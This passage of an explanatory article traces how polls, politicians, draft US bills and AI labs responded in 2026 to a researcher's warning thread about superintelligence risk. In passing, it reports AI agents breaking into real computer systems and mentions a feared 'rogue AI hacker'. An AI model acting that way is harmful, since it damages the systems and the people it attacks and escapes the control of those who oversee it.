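The 2023 warnings are slightly more likely to have changed opinion. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a sudden 10-point rise in the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking, and connected it with headlines about the one-sentence statement. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.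 But ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022, and millions of people had tried it by the 2023 survey, which could also explain the increase.

### Stopping and slowing

Support for a pause also predates Coxon's thread. The day after the thread, the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent, including 63 percent of Republicans, supported a proposal to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set rules and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams presented the result alongside the whistleblowers' warnings, but the survey came out so soon after the thread that most or all of the interviews must have taken place before it.

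Most Americans also supported a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of the question: one with no added context, one citing the technology leaders who wanted the pause, and one that also included their critics' arguments. Support was 57, 61 and 60 percent, respectively, so citing more than 1,000 worried experts raised support by at most a few points.

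Poll results change much more when respondents are offered a milder option. In Politico's September poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers chose "pace" over "pause", was closer to the typical voter's position than Coxon's temporary ban was.

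### What politicians did with the warnings

Within about 48 hours of the thread, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg writes that no earlier warning had drawn such an immediate and bipartisan political response. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

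Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their planned bill to pause AI development the week before Coxon resigned, although Lichtenberg and The Next Web both include Sanders in this response because he was preparing it. Data for Progress tested this proposal. Coxon and his colleagues gave Sanders a better argument for it. According to Common Dreams, Sanders wrote on 9 September that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could endanger humanity's future. He kept the builders' own opinion, which most of the "kill us all" headlines had cut.

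Other politicians also used the thread to support policies they already wanted. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned the resignations while promoting her FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee advanced models. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, had won his nomination in August partly by campaigning on fears about data centres. He borrowed the phrase "gambling with our lives" but applied it to different outcomes. He said even a 5 percent chance of a loose bioweapon, entrenched authoritarians or a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy was too much, and he asked for a pause on models and also on data centres, which Coxon had not mentioned. A week later Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

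The most prominent dismissal came from Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer. He told a defence industry conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and he credited Coxon with gathering everyone's fears into one well-written tweet. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Michael was hardly neutral about Anthropic, since his department was in court with the company over limits on military use of its models. He said at the same event that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The dispute doesn't make him wrong, but he had not answered Coxon's claim about what people at the labs believe.

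Several politicians quoted or described the warnings that week, so the warnings did change what they said. None of these examples shows a politician changing sides. Cruz may come closest, but he only called a risk scary, which commits him to very little.

### Bills and proposals by December

Three months later, in December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals, none of which Congress had passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones.

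| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan), revised | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Coxon and Pachocki asked for, and it has one Republican backer. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it this month, they would begin in mid-2028, after the year in which Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

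It's hard to say how much the warnings influenced these proposals. Trahan already had a bill when Coxon resigned. Coxon may have influenced the others, but their sponsors had also spent the summer and autumn reading about AI agents breaking into real computer systems, which would be a good reason to write a bill even without the researchers' warnings. Voters' anger about data centres gave them another reason.

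The companies' own proposals are easier to trace because the same few people wrote both them and the warnings. Four days after Coxon's thread, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the leading American labs to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it, as Landymore recounts. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

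Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. His essay came out before Coxon's thread, and OpenAI had endorsed pacing in July. The November proposal therefore looks more like a continuation of Pachocki's argument than a concession to Coxon's, though public alarm may have sped it up. Still, Pachocki had an advantage unrelated to his prose, since he is chief scientist of OpenAI, which adopted his suggestion.

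On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected to the use of perplexity as the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Voters may object more fundamentally to labs setting their own limits. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.
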